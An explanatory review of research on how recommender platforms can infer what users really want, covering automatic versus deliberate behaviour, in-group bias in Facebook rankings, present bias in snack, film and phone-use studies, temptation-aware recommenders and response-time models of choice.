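To test whether some online behaviours are more automatic than others, Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults in December 2022 about platforms they had used in the past month. For each behaviour, people reported whether they usually considered it carefully and how many seconds they thought about it first. The Facebook behaviours included scrolling past a post, commenting and adding a friend. Behaviours on the same platform differed widely in how carefully people said they considered them. The answers in seconds followed the same pattern but were much less precise.

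A platform could use the first question to rank its own measures by how automatic they are. For example, 20% of users might say they think carefully before clicking on an article, 40% before reading one to the end and 50% before commenting. If automaticity is the share of users who don't say this, clicking scores 0.8, reading to the end 0.6 and commenting 0.5. These scores are averages, and commenting "congratulations" under a wedding photo may take less thought than clicking on a long report about pensions, so it would be better to ask about each behaviour separately for different kinds of content.

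Some actions also look more deliberate than they are. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) ran a five-week field experiment with more than 3,000 US Facebook users and describe the way people come to follow news sources as passive. A platform could easily treat following a source as a considered choice, because following it shapes the feed long afterwards.

Behavioural records may lean towards automatic behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the things people do most often tend to be things they do quickly, so clicks and views will usually outnumber comments. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that fast, emotional reactions are also more consistent from one person to the next and therefore easier to predict, especially when people face more information than they can handle. Engineers who select a model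 for accurate prediction would then end up with the one that best predicts such reactions. The argument is plausible, but the 2026 paper offers a framework and no new data, so it doesn't establish how far real rankings lean towards automatic behaviour.

### Choosing films in a hurry

To find out whether automatic behaviour really is a worse guide to preference, researchers need a case where they know which way the error should go. Agan and colleagues chose prejudice. Psychologists have found in many settings that people favour their own group more when they act quickly, and many of those people would not endorse the favouritism if asked. The paper's model gives the chance that a user engages with an item as:

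P(engage) = 1/(1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Here u is the item's value to the user, and g is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise. The bias b is larger when people choose quickly. If u = 2, the user engages with 88% of own-group items. She engages with 83% of equally valuable out-group items if b = 0.2, and 73% if b = 0.5. An algorithm that ranks by engagement would put the out-group items lower in both cases, and much lower if it had learned from quick choices.

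In the first experiment, researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review under a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. About half the participants had five minutes, read that this was not much time, and could see a clock counting down in milliseconds. One of them called the timer "kind of scary to be honest". The remaining participants had fifteen minutes and read that this was plenty.

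When they weren't hurried, people chose films reviewed by someone of their own race or gender 0.9 percentage points more often than other films, a gap that could be due to chance. Hurrying them added 2.1 points, for a total gap of 3.0 points, compared with a rate of about 18% for out-group films. These figures come from the paper's regression table; its text gives slightly different ones, 1.4 and 3.1. Because the reviewers' names were assigned at random, the quality of the films can't explain the gap.

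A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the result. The own-group gap was 0.8 points without the hurry and 0.5 with it, and neither differed detectably from zero. The estimated effect of the hurry was −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.7 to 2.1. The first experiment's effect of 2.1 points is at the upper edge of that interval, so the second experiment is evidence against an effect of that size for white men but does not rule out a smaller one.

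Agan and colleagues also trained a ranking algorithm on each set of choices and tested each algorithm on people whose choices they had held back from training. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group films 2.7 places higher than other films, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher. In the second experiment, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9, even though the choices themselves showed no detectable bias. Their explanation is that averaging over similar cases removes noise and makes a small bias easier to see.

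That explanation is correct but incomplete, because averaging can preserve a fluke as well as a bias. If the hurried group in the second experiment chose a few more own-group films of some kind by chance, the algorithm would repeat that pattern in thousands of predictions, making it look like a precise result. To rule this out, the researchers would have to train the algorithm many times on fresh samples.

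The time pressure may also have been too mild. In the first experiment, people given fifteen minutes took 5.7 minutes on average and people given five took 3.8, so most of them probably had time to spare. Agan (2025), in the trial registration *Automating Automaticity*, planned a larger repeat with two sets of 1,600 white men, one with a five-minute limit and the other with a one-minute limit. The stated reason is that the team does not know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. The registration lists no results so far.

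### Two Facebook rankings

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. People react to posts in the News Feed many times a day and little depends on any one reaction, whereas adding a friend is rarer and matters more. Respondents in the survey of 300 people described adding a friend as the more deliberate act on all nine measures. The gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations and was 0.22 on a simple index of the measures, which psychologists would usually call small. If automaticity biases rankings, the News Feed should favour a user's own group more than People You May Know does.

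In 2020 the researchers recruited 662 US Facebook users for video calls. Each user shared their screen and scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feed, rating how much they wanted to see each one from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). An interviewer noted the apparent race of each person who had posted. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 suggested friends in the same way, but said how familiar each person was. The researchers repeated the study in India with about 200 users, defining groups by religion (Hindu or Muslim) instead of race.

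The next table gives the number of places by which own-group items ranked higher than out-group items that users had rated the same.

| Ranking | Items | Own-group advantage in places | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, News Feed | 28,747 | 1.19 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| US, People You May Know | 25,593 | −0.24 | −0.7 to 0.2 |
| India, News Feed | 7,864 | 1.11 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| India, People You May Know | 10,880 | 0.15 | −0.5 to 0.8 |

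The ranking did not follow users' interest very closely, so a difference of one place in 60 is larger by comparison than it may sound. In an analysis of the raw US ratings, being from the user's own group affected a post's rank about as much as 1.5 extra points of interest on the seven-point scale. The first ten places held 18% of all posts from people, and own-group posts in the US were 2.2 percentage points more likely to appear there. In India, the study found no detectable difference in the first ten.

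### What else could explain the difference

The ratings are evidence against the most obvious explanation, that users want to see more of their own group. Users gave own-group and out-group posts almost the same scores, and the table compares posts with equal scores.

To hide a preference for their own group out of embarrassment, users would have had to keep a running tally by race while rating 60 posts, and nobody had told them the study was about race. Interviewers asked 50 participants what they thought it was about, and none mentioned race. The researchers also asked one group of participants how they knew each person who had posted. The own-group advantage among people outside the family was still about 1.16 places, so family ties do not explain the result. The researchers did not report the same check for close friends, whom Facebook may favour for other reasons.

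The comparison with People You May Know is weaker because the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people behave, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how either works. Familiarity also differs from interest. Users were somewhat more familiar with the own-group people on the list, so comparing only equally familiar people could hide part of any bias.

The absence of bias in People You May Know is also less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers weighted the US sample to match the population, the News Feed figure stayed at 1.19, but the People You May Know figure rose to 0.35, with an interval reaching about 1.2. In India, the difference between the two rankings falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the estimates are treated as independent.

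Automaticity can be the cause only if users also favour their own group when they react to posts. Agan and colleagues checked the ten latest reactions or comments of 102 users and found that 59.9% were on own-group posts, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed. They take this as a sign of bias in users' behaviour. However, about a fifth of those first ten posts came from companies or other sources that were not people. The paper's totals imply that about 63% of the remaining posts were own-group, as were about 60% of posts from people in the whole sample. If users reacted only to posts from people, their reactions show no favouritism beyond the mix of posts on offer.

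The audits are good evidence that the News Feed ranked own-group posts higher than users' stated interest would justify, but only suggestive evidence that automatic behaviour was the reason.

In the third film experiment, 757 white men chose in a hurry from either a random list of films or a list ranked by an algorithm trained on hurried choices. The algorithm's ranking widened the own-group gap in their choices by 3.5 points. The clicks a platform collects from a biased ranking therefore exaggerate its users' bias.

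### Where measures of the same content diverge

A platform can compare more automatic behaviours, such as clicks, with less automatic ones, such as comments, for each kind of content. Suppose that its posts average one comment for every 20 clicks. Gardening posts match the average, but posts about celebrity quarrels get one comment for every 100 clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using such divergences to identify where the inversion problem is serious. The platform can predict behaviour as usual for gardening posts, but it should find out what the extra clicks on posts about quarrels mean before it shows people more of those posts.

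Agan and colleagues describe two ways to use this to correct rankings. If the platform has asked a small sample of users which posts they wanted to see, it can train a model to predict, from a post's features, how far clicks depart from those answers. It then adjusts each post's ranking by the predicted error. Nobody has to specify in advance which groups or topics are affected, because the model can pick up any pattern the features capture. Without a survey, the platform can predict the gap between a more automatic behaviour and a less automatic one, and scale that gap up to estimate the whole bias.

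Behavioural measures can also diverge for reasons other than how automatic each behaviour is. People may read a post about an illness carefully but not want to discuss it in public, and they finish short articles more often than long ones. A user who clicks on 100 posts about a cancer treatment and comments on only one is not clicking on impulse. A small, inexpensive survey on the topics where the measures diverge would tell these cases apart.

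The diagnostic can also miss automatic behaviour, and this error is harder to catch. It detects impulse only when impulse affects some measures more than others. An insulting political post may provoke clicks and angry comments in the usual proportion, so the two measures agree even though both responses are automatic.

### Why reweighting falls short

Giving comments more weight than clicks reduces a bias they share but can't remove it. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a refinement, choosing weights that balance plentiful but biased clicks against comments that are less biased but scarcer and noisier. This too can reduce the shared bias but not remove it.

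Suppose a feed shows equal numbers of own-group and out-group posts. Own-group posts get 60% of the clicks and out-group posts get 40%, a bias of 20 points. Comments split 57% to 43%, a bias of 14 points. Weighting clicks and comments equally gives a bias of 17 points, and putting all the weight on comments still leaves 14. The people running the platform want to know how large the bias would be if users chose with full deliberation, because that is the part of the bias users would keep on reflection.

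In the invented scores from earlier, clicking has an automaticity of 0.8 and commenting 0.5. If the bias falls in a straight line, it drops 2 points for every 0.1 decrease in automaticity and reaches 4 when automaticity is zero. If it falls exponentially, by the same proportion at each step, it drops more and more slowly, to about 8. It could also drop faster and faster, to 0. The table also gives each curve's prediction for reading to the end, which has an automaticity of 0.6.

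| Shape of the curve | Clicking (0.8) | Reading to the end (0.6) | Commenting (0.5) | Full deliberation (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 | 16.0 | 14 | 4 |
| Exponential | 20 | 15.8 | 14 | 7.7 |
| Steepening | 20 | 16.2 | 14 | 0 |

All three curves fit the clicks and comments perfectly, so more data on either can't help the platform choose between the curves. Adding reading to the end as a third measure hardly helps, because its predicted bias differs by only 0.2 points from one curve to the next. A platform with millions of users could measure the bias that precisely, but its automaticity score for reading comes from a survey. With 576 respondents, the score would have a margin of error of about 0.04, enough to move the predicted bias by 0.8 points.

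The choice has to come from a theory of how automaticity works. The straight line would be right if people sometimes acted automatically and sometimes deliberately, with nothing in between. An automaticity of 0.8 would then mean that 80% of clicks were automatic, with a bias of 24 points, and the other 20% were deliberate, with a bias of 4. The exponential curve would be right if each equal increase in attention removed the same fraction of the remaining bias. Psychologists seldom state their theories in this form.

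Extrapolation magnifies errors even when the theory is right. Extending the straight line to zero means multiplying the bias in comments by 8/3 and subtracting 5/3 of the bias in clicks. If each bias estimate has a margin of error of 1 point, the result has a margin of about 3 points.

A platform that can't choose between the three curves can still put a range on the bias users would keep on reflection. If one of the curves is right, that bias is between 0 and 8 points, so at least 12 of the 20 points in the click data come from automatic behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend reporting a range like this, which they compare to the uncertainty interval around a statistical estimate.

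### Whether automaticity is one thing

The extrapolation puts every behaviour on a single scale from deliberate to automatic. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and Bargh himself argued that no such scale exists, because the four features often don't occur together. A skilled typist, for example, means to type each word and can stop at any moment, as in deliberate behaviour, but she types with little effort and isn't aware of what her fingers are doing, as in automatic behaviour.

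Averaging the four features can hide differences that matter for inferring preferences. Someone who reads the same newspaper every morning may do so with little awareness or effort, but she means to read it and could easily stop. Someone else puts effort into a long, angry reply and knows what provoked her, but she hadn't meant to get involved and can't make herself stop. If each automatic feature scores 1 and each deliberate one scores 0, both actions average 0.5, even though the newspaper habit is much better evidence of what the person wants.

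In judging what people prefer, intention and control should count for more than efficiency. An action that someone didn't mean to start, or couldn't stop, is poor evidence of what they want, but an action that takes little effort may be good evidence. In the Facebook survey, the measures on which adding a friend and reacting to a post differed most should therefore be weighted by the feature each captures. The largest gap, 0.53 standard deviations, was for careful consideration, which doesn't correspond neatly to any one of the four features of automaticity.

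Gera, Camerer and O'Doherty, in *Two facets of automaticity*, distinguish automatic execution, which concerns how a person performs an action, from automatic selection, which concerns whether she performs it and which action she picks. They measured execution by how fast and smoothly people carried out a practised action, and selection by whether people kept doing it once its outcome had lost its value. Across five datasets with 1,065 participants, those with more fluent movements were less prone to carry on out of habit. A platform that wants to learn users' preferences needs to know whether they selected an action automatically, and a quick, fluent swipe is evidence only of automatic execution.

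Frequency is also an imperfect guide. *Powerful Instructions*, a review of research on newly instructed tasks, reports that such tasks can become automatic without practice. A person who decides to save every lentil recipe may then do so without further thought, though each save carries out her deliberate decision.

These findings count against ranking behaviours by a single score, but a platform can still use the features separately. It could ask users how often they open an app without meaning to or find it hard to stop, and give less weight to behaviours that are often unintended or hard to stop, regardless of the effort they take. The extrapolation would then need separate curves for intention and control, and psychologists don't know the shape of either.

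### Skill and settled taste

With enough practice, an automatic response can be a better guide to a person's preferences than a deliberate one. A keen listener may skip a song after two seconds because she has heard thousands like it and knows she won't enjoy it. If a survey made her stop and think, she might talk herself into liking it. Research on response times has found that a fast choice can also be a sign of a strong preference.

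People get this kind of practice with only some judgements. The listener finds out within minutes whether she was right about a song, so her quick judgements improve with practice. Someone who watches videos on her phone at midnight is tired the next morning, and may not connect her tiredness with any particular video. Quick choices are therefore likely to be a better guide to what people enjoy in the moment than to how they want to spend an evening. There is a separate dispute about which of these is the person's real preference.

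Platforms could borrow the test that Gera and colleagues used, in which an outcome loses its value and the researchers see whether the action continues. Outcomes often lose their value for users too, such as when someone who has been clicking on sofas buys one and no longer needs another. If her clicks stop within a day or two, they were tracking what she wanted, even if she gave each one little thought. If she is still clicking a month later, she may simply enjoy looking at sofas, or the clicks may have become a habit, and the platform would have to ask her which.

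## Choices made in advance and limits people set on themselves

A person choosing on Monday what to watch on Friday isn't tempted by a video that is already playing, so her choice should be closer to her deliberate preference than the one she makes on Friday night. The two choices can also be between exactly the same options. Clicks and comments are harder to compare because they are different acts that people may perform for different reasons.

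### Present bias and β

Economists use the term present bias for the extra weight that people give to whatever happens now. The usual model of it is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson popularised in 1997. A person choosing now values a series of experiences at:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what she gets from the present period, u₁ what she gets from the next one, and so on. The factor δ reduces the value of each experience by the same proportion for every period of delay. *Four days later in Cincinnati* describes β as a "one time" discount, which applies to everything in the future, however near. If β is 1 there is no present bias, and if β is 0.5 everything later counts for half.

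On its own, δ never makes a person switch between two options just because both have come closer, since it scales both values equally. But β can. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, give an example that fits a choice between fruit and crisps. The fruit is worth 25 in the period when the person eats it and 200 in the next, while the crisps are worth 100 in each. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the values are:

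| | Fruit | Crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one period ahead | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
| Choosing when about to eat | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |

She picks fruit in advance and crisps when the time comes. With these numbers, she would pick fruit in advance whatever her β, but would switch to crisps only if β was below 0.75. A single switch therefore shows that β is below 0.75 but doesn't give its exact value.

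To estimate β, researchers have to vary the size of a harm or benefit. Suppose that on Monday a viewer would agree to watch an extra episode on Friday if she lost no more than 60 minutes of sleep. On Friday night, she would watch it even if she lost up to 90. On Monday, both the pleasure and Saturday's tiredness are in the future, so β applies to both and cancels out, and the episode is worth 60 minutes of lost sleep to her. On Friday, β applies only to the tiredness, so 60 = β × 90 and β is 2/3. The calculation assumes that every lost minute does the same harm and that nothing except the delay changed between Monday and Friday.

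### Snacks a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam, without telling them it was an experiment. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. When the researchers came back, they told people they could have any of the snacks, and recorded which one each person took.

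Some people made the first choice just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers varied the delivery time in the same way, which gave four groups of 50. The table's figures for delivery day are derived from the paper's counts of people who switched.

| State when choosing in advance | State at delivery | Unhealthy choices in advance | Unhealthy choices at delivery |
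|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Just fed | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Just fed | 44% | 82% |
| Just fed | Just fed | 26% | 70% |

Averaged over the groups, unhealthy choices rose from 51% to 83%. About 70 of the 99 people who had first chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had changed their minds at random, far more would have switched to fruit.

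Hunger can't explain the whole shift. Among people who had just eaten lunch on both occasions, 26% chose an unhealthy snack in advance and 70% chose one at delivery.

However, people who were hungry when they chose a snack in advance picked unhealthy ones about 20 percentage points more often than people who had just eaten, even when both groups would receive their snack at the same time of day. An advance choice therefore partly reflects how the person felt when making it. If a streaming service asked people at midnight what they wanted to watch next week, their answers would depend partly on what they felt like watching at midnight.

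The experiment is strong evidence that immediacy pushes choices in one direction, but it doesn't determine β, because nobody varied how tempting the snacks were. A β only a little below 1 could move many people if most of them were close to indifferent between crisps and fruit, but β would have to be much lower to move as many if their tastes differed widely. If the ratio of the crisps' immediate advantage to the fruit's later advantage has a log-normal distribution across people, the shift from 26% to 70% fits a β of about 0.75 when the standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm is 0.25, and about 0.31 when it is 1.

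The gap may also understate the effect of immediacy, because some people stuck to their plans. Many felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, and the researchers had to remind them they could change.

### Films for tonight and for later

In a similar experiment, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999, *Mixing virtue and vice*) measured which film people picked for each of three dates. The list of 24 included lowbrow films such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and highbrow ones such as *Schindler's List*. When people chose for the same evening, 66% picked a lowbrow film, compared with 37% when they chose for a week later and 29% for two weeks later.

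Part of that fall may come from a taste for variety. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, report that people who choose several things at once for future use pick a more varied set than people who choose each one just before using it. Someone who picks a comedy for tonight and wants a mixture has to pick something else for next week, so the lowbrow share would fall even without present bias. In the film experiment, choosing everything at once increased both the variety and the number of highbrow films. In the snack experiment, each person chose only one snack at a time, so a taste for variety could not have had this effect.

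Advance choices may also misrepresent how much variety people want. If people overestimate this when choosing ahead, the choice they make on the night is the better guide to their taste for variety. The 1999 paper ends with the question of whether choosing in advance or choosing one at a time comes closer to what people "really" want.

### How long rented DVDs stay at home

In both experiments, researchers had to ask people to choose twice, but Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental company, recorded both choices as part of its normal business. Its customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted and paid a flat monthly fee to have three discs at home at a time. They added films to the list to watch later, then chose which of the discs at home to watch now. The company didn't know when customers watched a film, but it knew when they returned each disc.

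Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months. They measured how many days a customer kept each disc and whether two discs came back in the opposite order from the one in which the customer had listed them. To estimate how much people felt they should watch each film and how much they wanted to, the researchers asked 145 American volunteers to rate a sample of films on both scales. They then used each film's genre, age and other details to predict scores for the rest.

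Customers kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation its score moved from "want" towards "should", or about six hours on the average rental of 12 days. They were predicted to keep a wartime documentary a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, which was near the opposite end of the scale.

The order of return showed a similar pattern. Customers returned a pair of films in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film on the list was the more highbrow of the two, and 11.3% of the time when it was the more lowbrow. Most reversals therefore had nothing to do with highbrow films. The true effect may be larger, since in some pairs the customer must have watched the first film before the second arrived.

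These differences are real on average but are a poor guide to any one customer. Among the 3,915 customers who had rented enough for a separate estimate, 55% tended to keep highbrow films longer, compared with about half expected by chance. A platform with similar records could use them to compare types of content across many users, but shouldn't conclude from one unwatched documentary that the viewer has poor self-control.

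### Other reasons for changing one's mind

People may have learned something between the two choices. A customer who lists a film on Monday may hear on Thursday that it is dull. But bad reports should put people off lowbrow films too, and the 11.3% figure for lowbrow-first pairs suggests how often customers reverse the order for reasons unrelated to present bias. New information matters less for snacks, since people already know what an apple tastes like. It matters much more for news, because an article saved on Monday may be out of date by Friday. A platform would need to check whether people abandon saved articles about serious subjects more often than other saved articles of the same age.

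Changes of mood are harder to rule out. Customers might keep a serious film at home because they are rarely in the mood for it but want it there when they are. Milkman and colleagues argue that experience would not weaken such a sensible habit, yet customers who had rented more films kept highbrow ones for less extra time. For a customer one standard deviation above the average number of rentals, the effect was about 1.3% instead of 2.1%. Experienced customers might instead have learned that they had misjudged their moods, but then they should have started renting fewer highbrow films, and they did not.

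The researchers also surveyed 121 people who had rented DVDs and returned them in this reversed order. 64.5% said the more tempting film had been more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they were saving the serious one for the right mood. Only 4.1% said they had kept the serious film because they liked it so much. Since people could choose only from these three answers, the survey offers modest support for present bias.

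People may make some advance choices because they like to think of themselves as readers of long novels or viewers of documentaries, with no real plan to follow through. The Quickflix fee makes this less likely, because an unwatched documentary took up one of the three places the customer paid for. People give up nothing by adding a film to a free watchlist, so doing so is weaker evidence of what they want to watch. The snack choices also suggest that people partly meant their first choice, since it affected what they took a week later.

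Even a choice that someone fails to act on for months may be sincere. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recount in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The same author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a platform could mistake a sincere preference for an insincere one if it looked only at evenings when the viewer had more tempting options.

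### Limits on phone use

Setting a limit is a more demanding test of preference than adding something to a list, because it removes an option the person may later want. Someone whose choices always matched her plans would have no reason to set one.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube. The researchers offered one group $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over about three weeks. They gave another group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, with limits that took effect the next day.

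The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. The researchers take this as evidence that use is habit-forming, since less use in one period led to less in the next.

More than three-quarters of the people offered the limits used them without being paid to. The limits reduced average use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People could use the limits to hold themselves to an earlier plan, so the reduction is good evidence that some of their usual use was unwanted, judged by that plan.

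Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted a model to these results. The bonus shows how much people cut their use for a known price per hour. Their use of the limits shows how much temptation they expect, and the gap between their forecast and actual use shows how much they fail to expect. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, because the model also counts unforeseen temptation and the habits that temptation builds. The estimate depends on the model being right about both. It also takes people's earlier plans as the standard, and philosophers dispute whether those plans deserve priority over later choices.

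People can be mistaken in wanting a limit. Milkman and colleagues cite a study of gym members who bought flat-fee contracts although paying per visit would have been cheaper. If they hoped the contract would make them exercise more, they overestimated its effect. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit on a video app may likewise forget that she uses it to follow recipes. Counting who sets limits also leaves out people who need one but don't set it because they don't foresee temptation.

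There is some evidence that people with more present bias are more likely to want limits on themselves. In a study in the Philippines that Milkman and colleagues also describe, a bank offered former clients a savings account that restricted their access to the money. Women who showed more present bias in hypothetical choices were more likely to open the account. The study did not confirm this for men.

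Keeping the same limit for three months is better evidence of a settled wish than setting it on the first day. Someone who raises next week's limit at breakfast has probably decided that the old one was too strict, whereas someone who lifts tonight's limit at midnight, with a video half finished, may be giving in to the impulse that the limit was meant to restrain.

### Unwanted time and regret

When someone sets a time limit on an app, or says how long she wants to use it over the coming day, a platform can measure how far she goes over. If she wants to spend 45 minutes on videos and spends 70, her desired time minus her actual time is −25 minutes, meaning 25 minutes of unwanted use.

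The difference can also be positive. If the same person wants to spend 20 minutes on a language course but manages only 5, the difference is +15. Adding the two figures gives −10, which hides most of both problems, so a platform should keep them separate. It should also average each figure over many days, because a person may sometimes have a good reason to stay longer than planned, such as a friend posting wedding photographs.

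Unwanted time is useful for finding problems but is a poor thing to minimise, as Kleinberg and colleagues warned of the overrun. Suppose a user gains 2 from each wanted minute and loses 1 from each unwanted minute. On a good feed, she wants to stay for 30 minutes but stays for 40, for a net gain of 50. On a dull feed, she wants to stay for 5 minutes and does, for a gain of 10. A platform that minimised unwanted time would choose the dull feed.

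Measuring regret against the best alternative is also flawed, because a suggestion can have zero regret and still leave the person worse off. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define the regret of a suggested activity as the value of the best activity available minus the value of the suggested one, after travel costs. Suppose a person can drive to either of two restaurants, and one trip would leave her 1 unit worse off than staying at home and the other 3 units worse off. If staying at home isn't on the list of activities, recommending the first restaurant gives a regret of zero. Uğurel and Yabe therefore define a separate test, under which a system makes a suggestion only if the trip is likely enough to be worth its cost. They study both tests with simulated travellers, because nobody can observe what would have happened to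 real ones without the suggestion.

### A recommender that allows for temptation

If a platform knew which films people would choose in advance, it might simply recommend those. Anwar and colleagues argue that this often fails, because people don't have to watch what the platform recommends. Their model gives each item two values for each user. Enrichment (u) is what the user really wants to maximise, and temptation (v) is the item's immediate appeal. The user picks whichever option has the highest choice score:

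choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower λ gives temptation more influence. The options always include one outside the platform. This model concerns what people choose, whereas the 2022 model by Kleinberg and colleagues concerns how long they stay.

Suppose that λ is 0.25 and a user has a free hour. Her alternative to watching a video is either online gambling (u = 0, v = 8), which has a choice score of 6, or studying for an exam (u = 12, v = 3), which has a choice score of 5.25. The table shows how much enrichment she ends up with for each of three videos the platform could recommend.

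| Recommended video | u | v | Choice score | Enrichment if the alternative is gambling | Enrichment if the alternative is studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Popular science | 6 | 7 | 6.75 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, popular science is the best recommendation. The lecture is the most enriching video, but it isn't tempting enough to keep her from gambling. If she would otherwise study, the lecture is the best recommendation because she will ignore it and study. Showing the cat video alongside popular science would hurt her in both cases, since she would choose the cat video.

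Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full information about its videos and the likely alternatives can do no better than to take one choice at a time, recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. In the example, popular science is the better recommendation if the alternative is gambling more than half the time, and the lecture is better if the alternative is usually studying.

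To estimate u and v, the method combines choices with ratings. It assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating takes more thought. If the weight on enrichment is 0.75 in ratings and 0.25 in choices, the cat video has a rating score of 3.75 and a choice score of 7.25. With both weights known, the platform can solve for enrichment:

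u = 1.5 × rating score − 0.5 × choice score = 2

A platform that took ratings at face value would estimate the video's enrichment at 3.75, nearly twice the true value. In practice the platform would not know the weights, so the method estimates them together with each user's tastes by finding the values that best fit all the ratings and choices.

The platform also needs information about users' lives elsewhere. The method assumes that the platform can tell when someone has turned down all its recommendations, and that a short survey can establish how enriching people's alternatives are on average. It also assumes that an alternative's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score, which looks doubtful because the most tempting alternatives may also be the least worthwhile. In the example, the user would choose a video with a choice score of 5.5 over studying but not over gambling. If the two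 alternatives are equally common, the method would assign an average enrichment of 6 whenever she turned the video down, although she would turn it down only to gamble.

Anwar and colleagues tested the recommender on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items and 100 outside alternatives. It gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the values. When the outside alternatives were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment because it kept users away from those alternatives.

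The researchers also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so they reconstructed plausible offers from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, fitted their model to the data, and treated the fitted values as the truth when they compared recommenders. The new method again performed best, which shows that it can work with a realistic spread of film ratings. The test can't show whether real users behave as the model predicts, because it assumes that they do.

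Testing the recommender on a live platform would require a measure of success other than clicks or viewing time. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between this recommender and one based on engagement, and expect users to choose this one. That choice would also be made in advance, and some users might make it for the same reason people fill watchlists with documentaries. Asking them again a month later, at a calm time of day, would show whether they still wanted it after using it.

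## Response times, gaze and hesitation

Few platforms ask users to make the same choice twice, but most could record how long each choice takes. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and a 1937 study found that they similarly take longer to choose between colours they like about equally. Response times might therefore show how strongly someone prefers what they picked, although people also choose quickly when they act on impulse.

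### How evidence builds up to a choice

The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, explains why close choices take longer. Suppose a viewer is choosing between a documentary and a comedy. In the model, she gathers evidence in small, noisy steps about which she prefers. Evidence for the documentary moves a running total up, and evidence for the comedy moves it down. She picks the documentary if the total first reaches a threshold a, and the comedy if it first reaches −a. On average the total moves at a rate u, which is the documentary's value to her minus the comedy's. Because of the noise, the total sometimes reaches the wrong threshold first.

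In the simplest case, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses, the total starts at zero and the thresholds stay fixed. The model then gives:

chance of choosing the documentary = 1/(1 + e^(−2au))

mean decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au), or a² when u = 0

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A larger difference in value makes choices both faster and more consistent. A higher threshold, a, also makes choices more consistent but slows them down, so it measures how cautious the person is. The time a computer records is longer than the decision time because it includes reading the options and pressing a button. The simplest version of the model treats this extra time as constant.

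Suppose that Ana and Ben each pick documentaries over comedies 90% of the time, but Ana takes 0.73 seconds to decide on average and Ben takes 2.9. The formulas give a caution level of a = 1 and a preference strength of u = 1.1 for Ana, and a = 2 and u = 0.55 for Ben. Ben's preference is half as strong as Ana's, but he is more cautious, so he chooses just as consistently. A platform would miss this difference if it only counted choices, and exaggerate it if it looked only at speed, since Ben takes four times as long. The comparison assumes that their evidence is equally noisy, because u is defined relative to the noise.

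### Stopping the clock

People who repeatedly face the same two options often vary their choice. Economists usually assume that the option someone picks more often has the higher average value to her. This is safe if the random variation in how she values them is symmetric, but choices alone can't show whether it is. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can sometimes replace the assumption.

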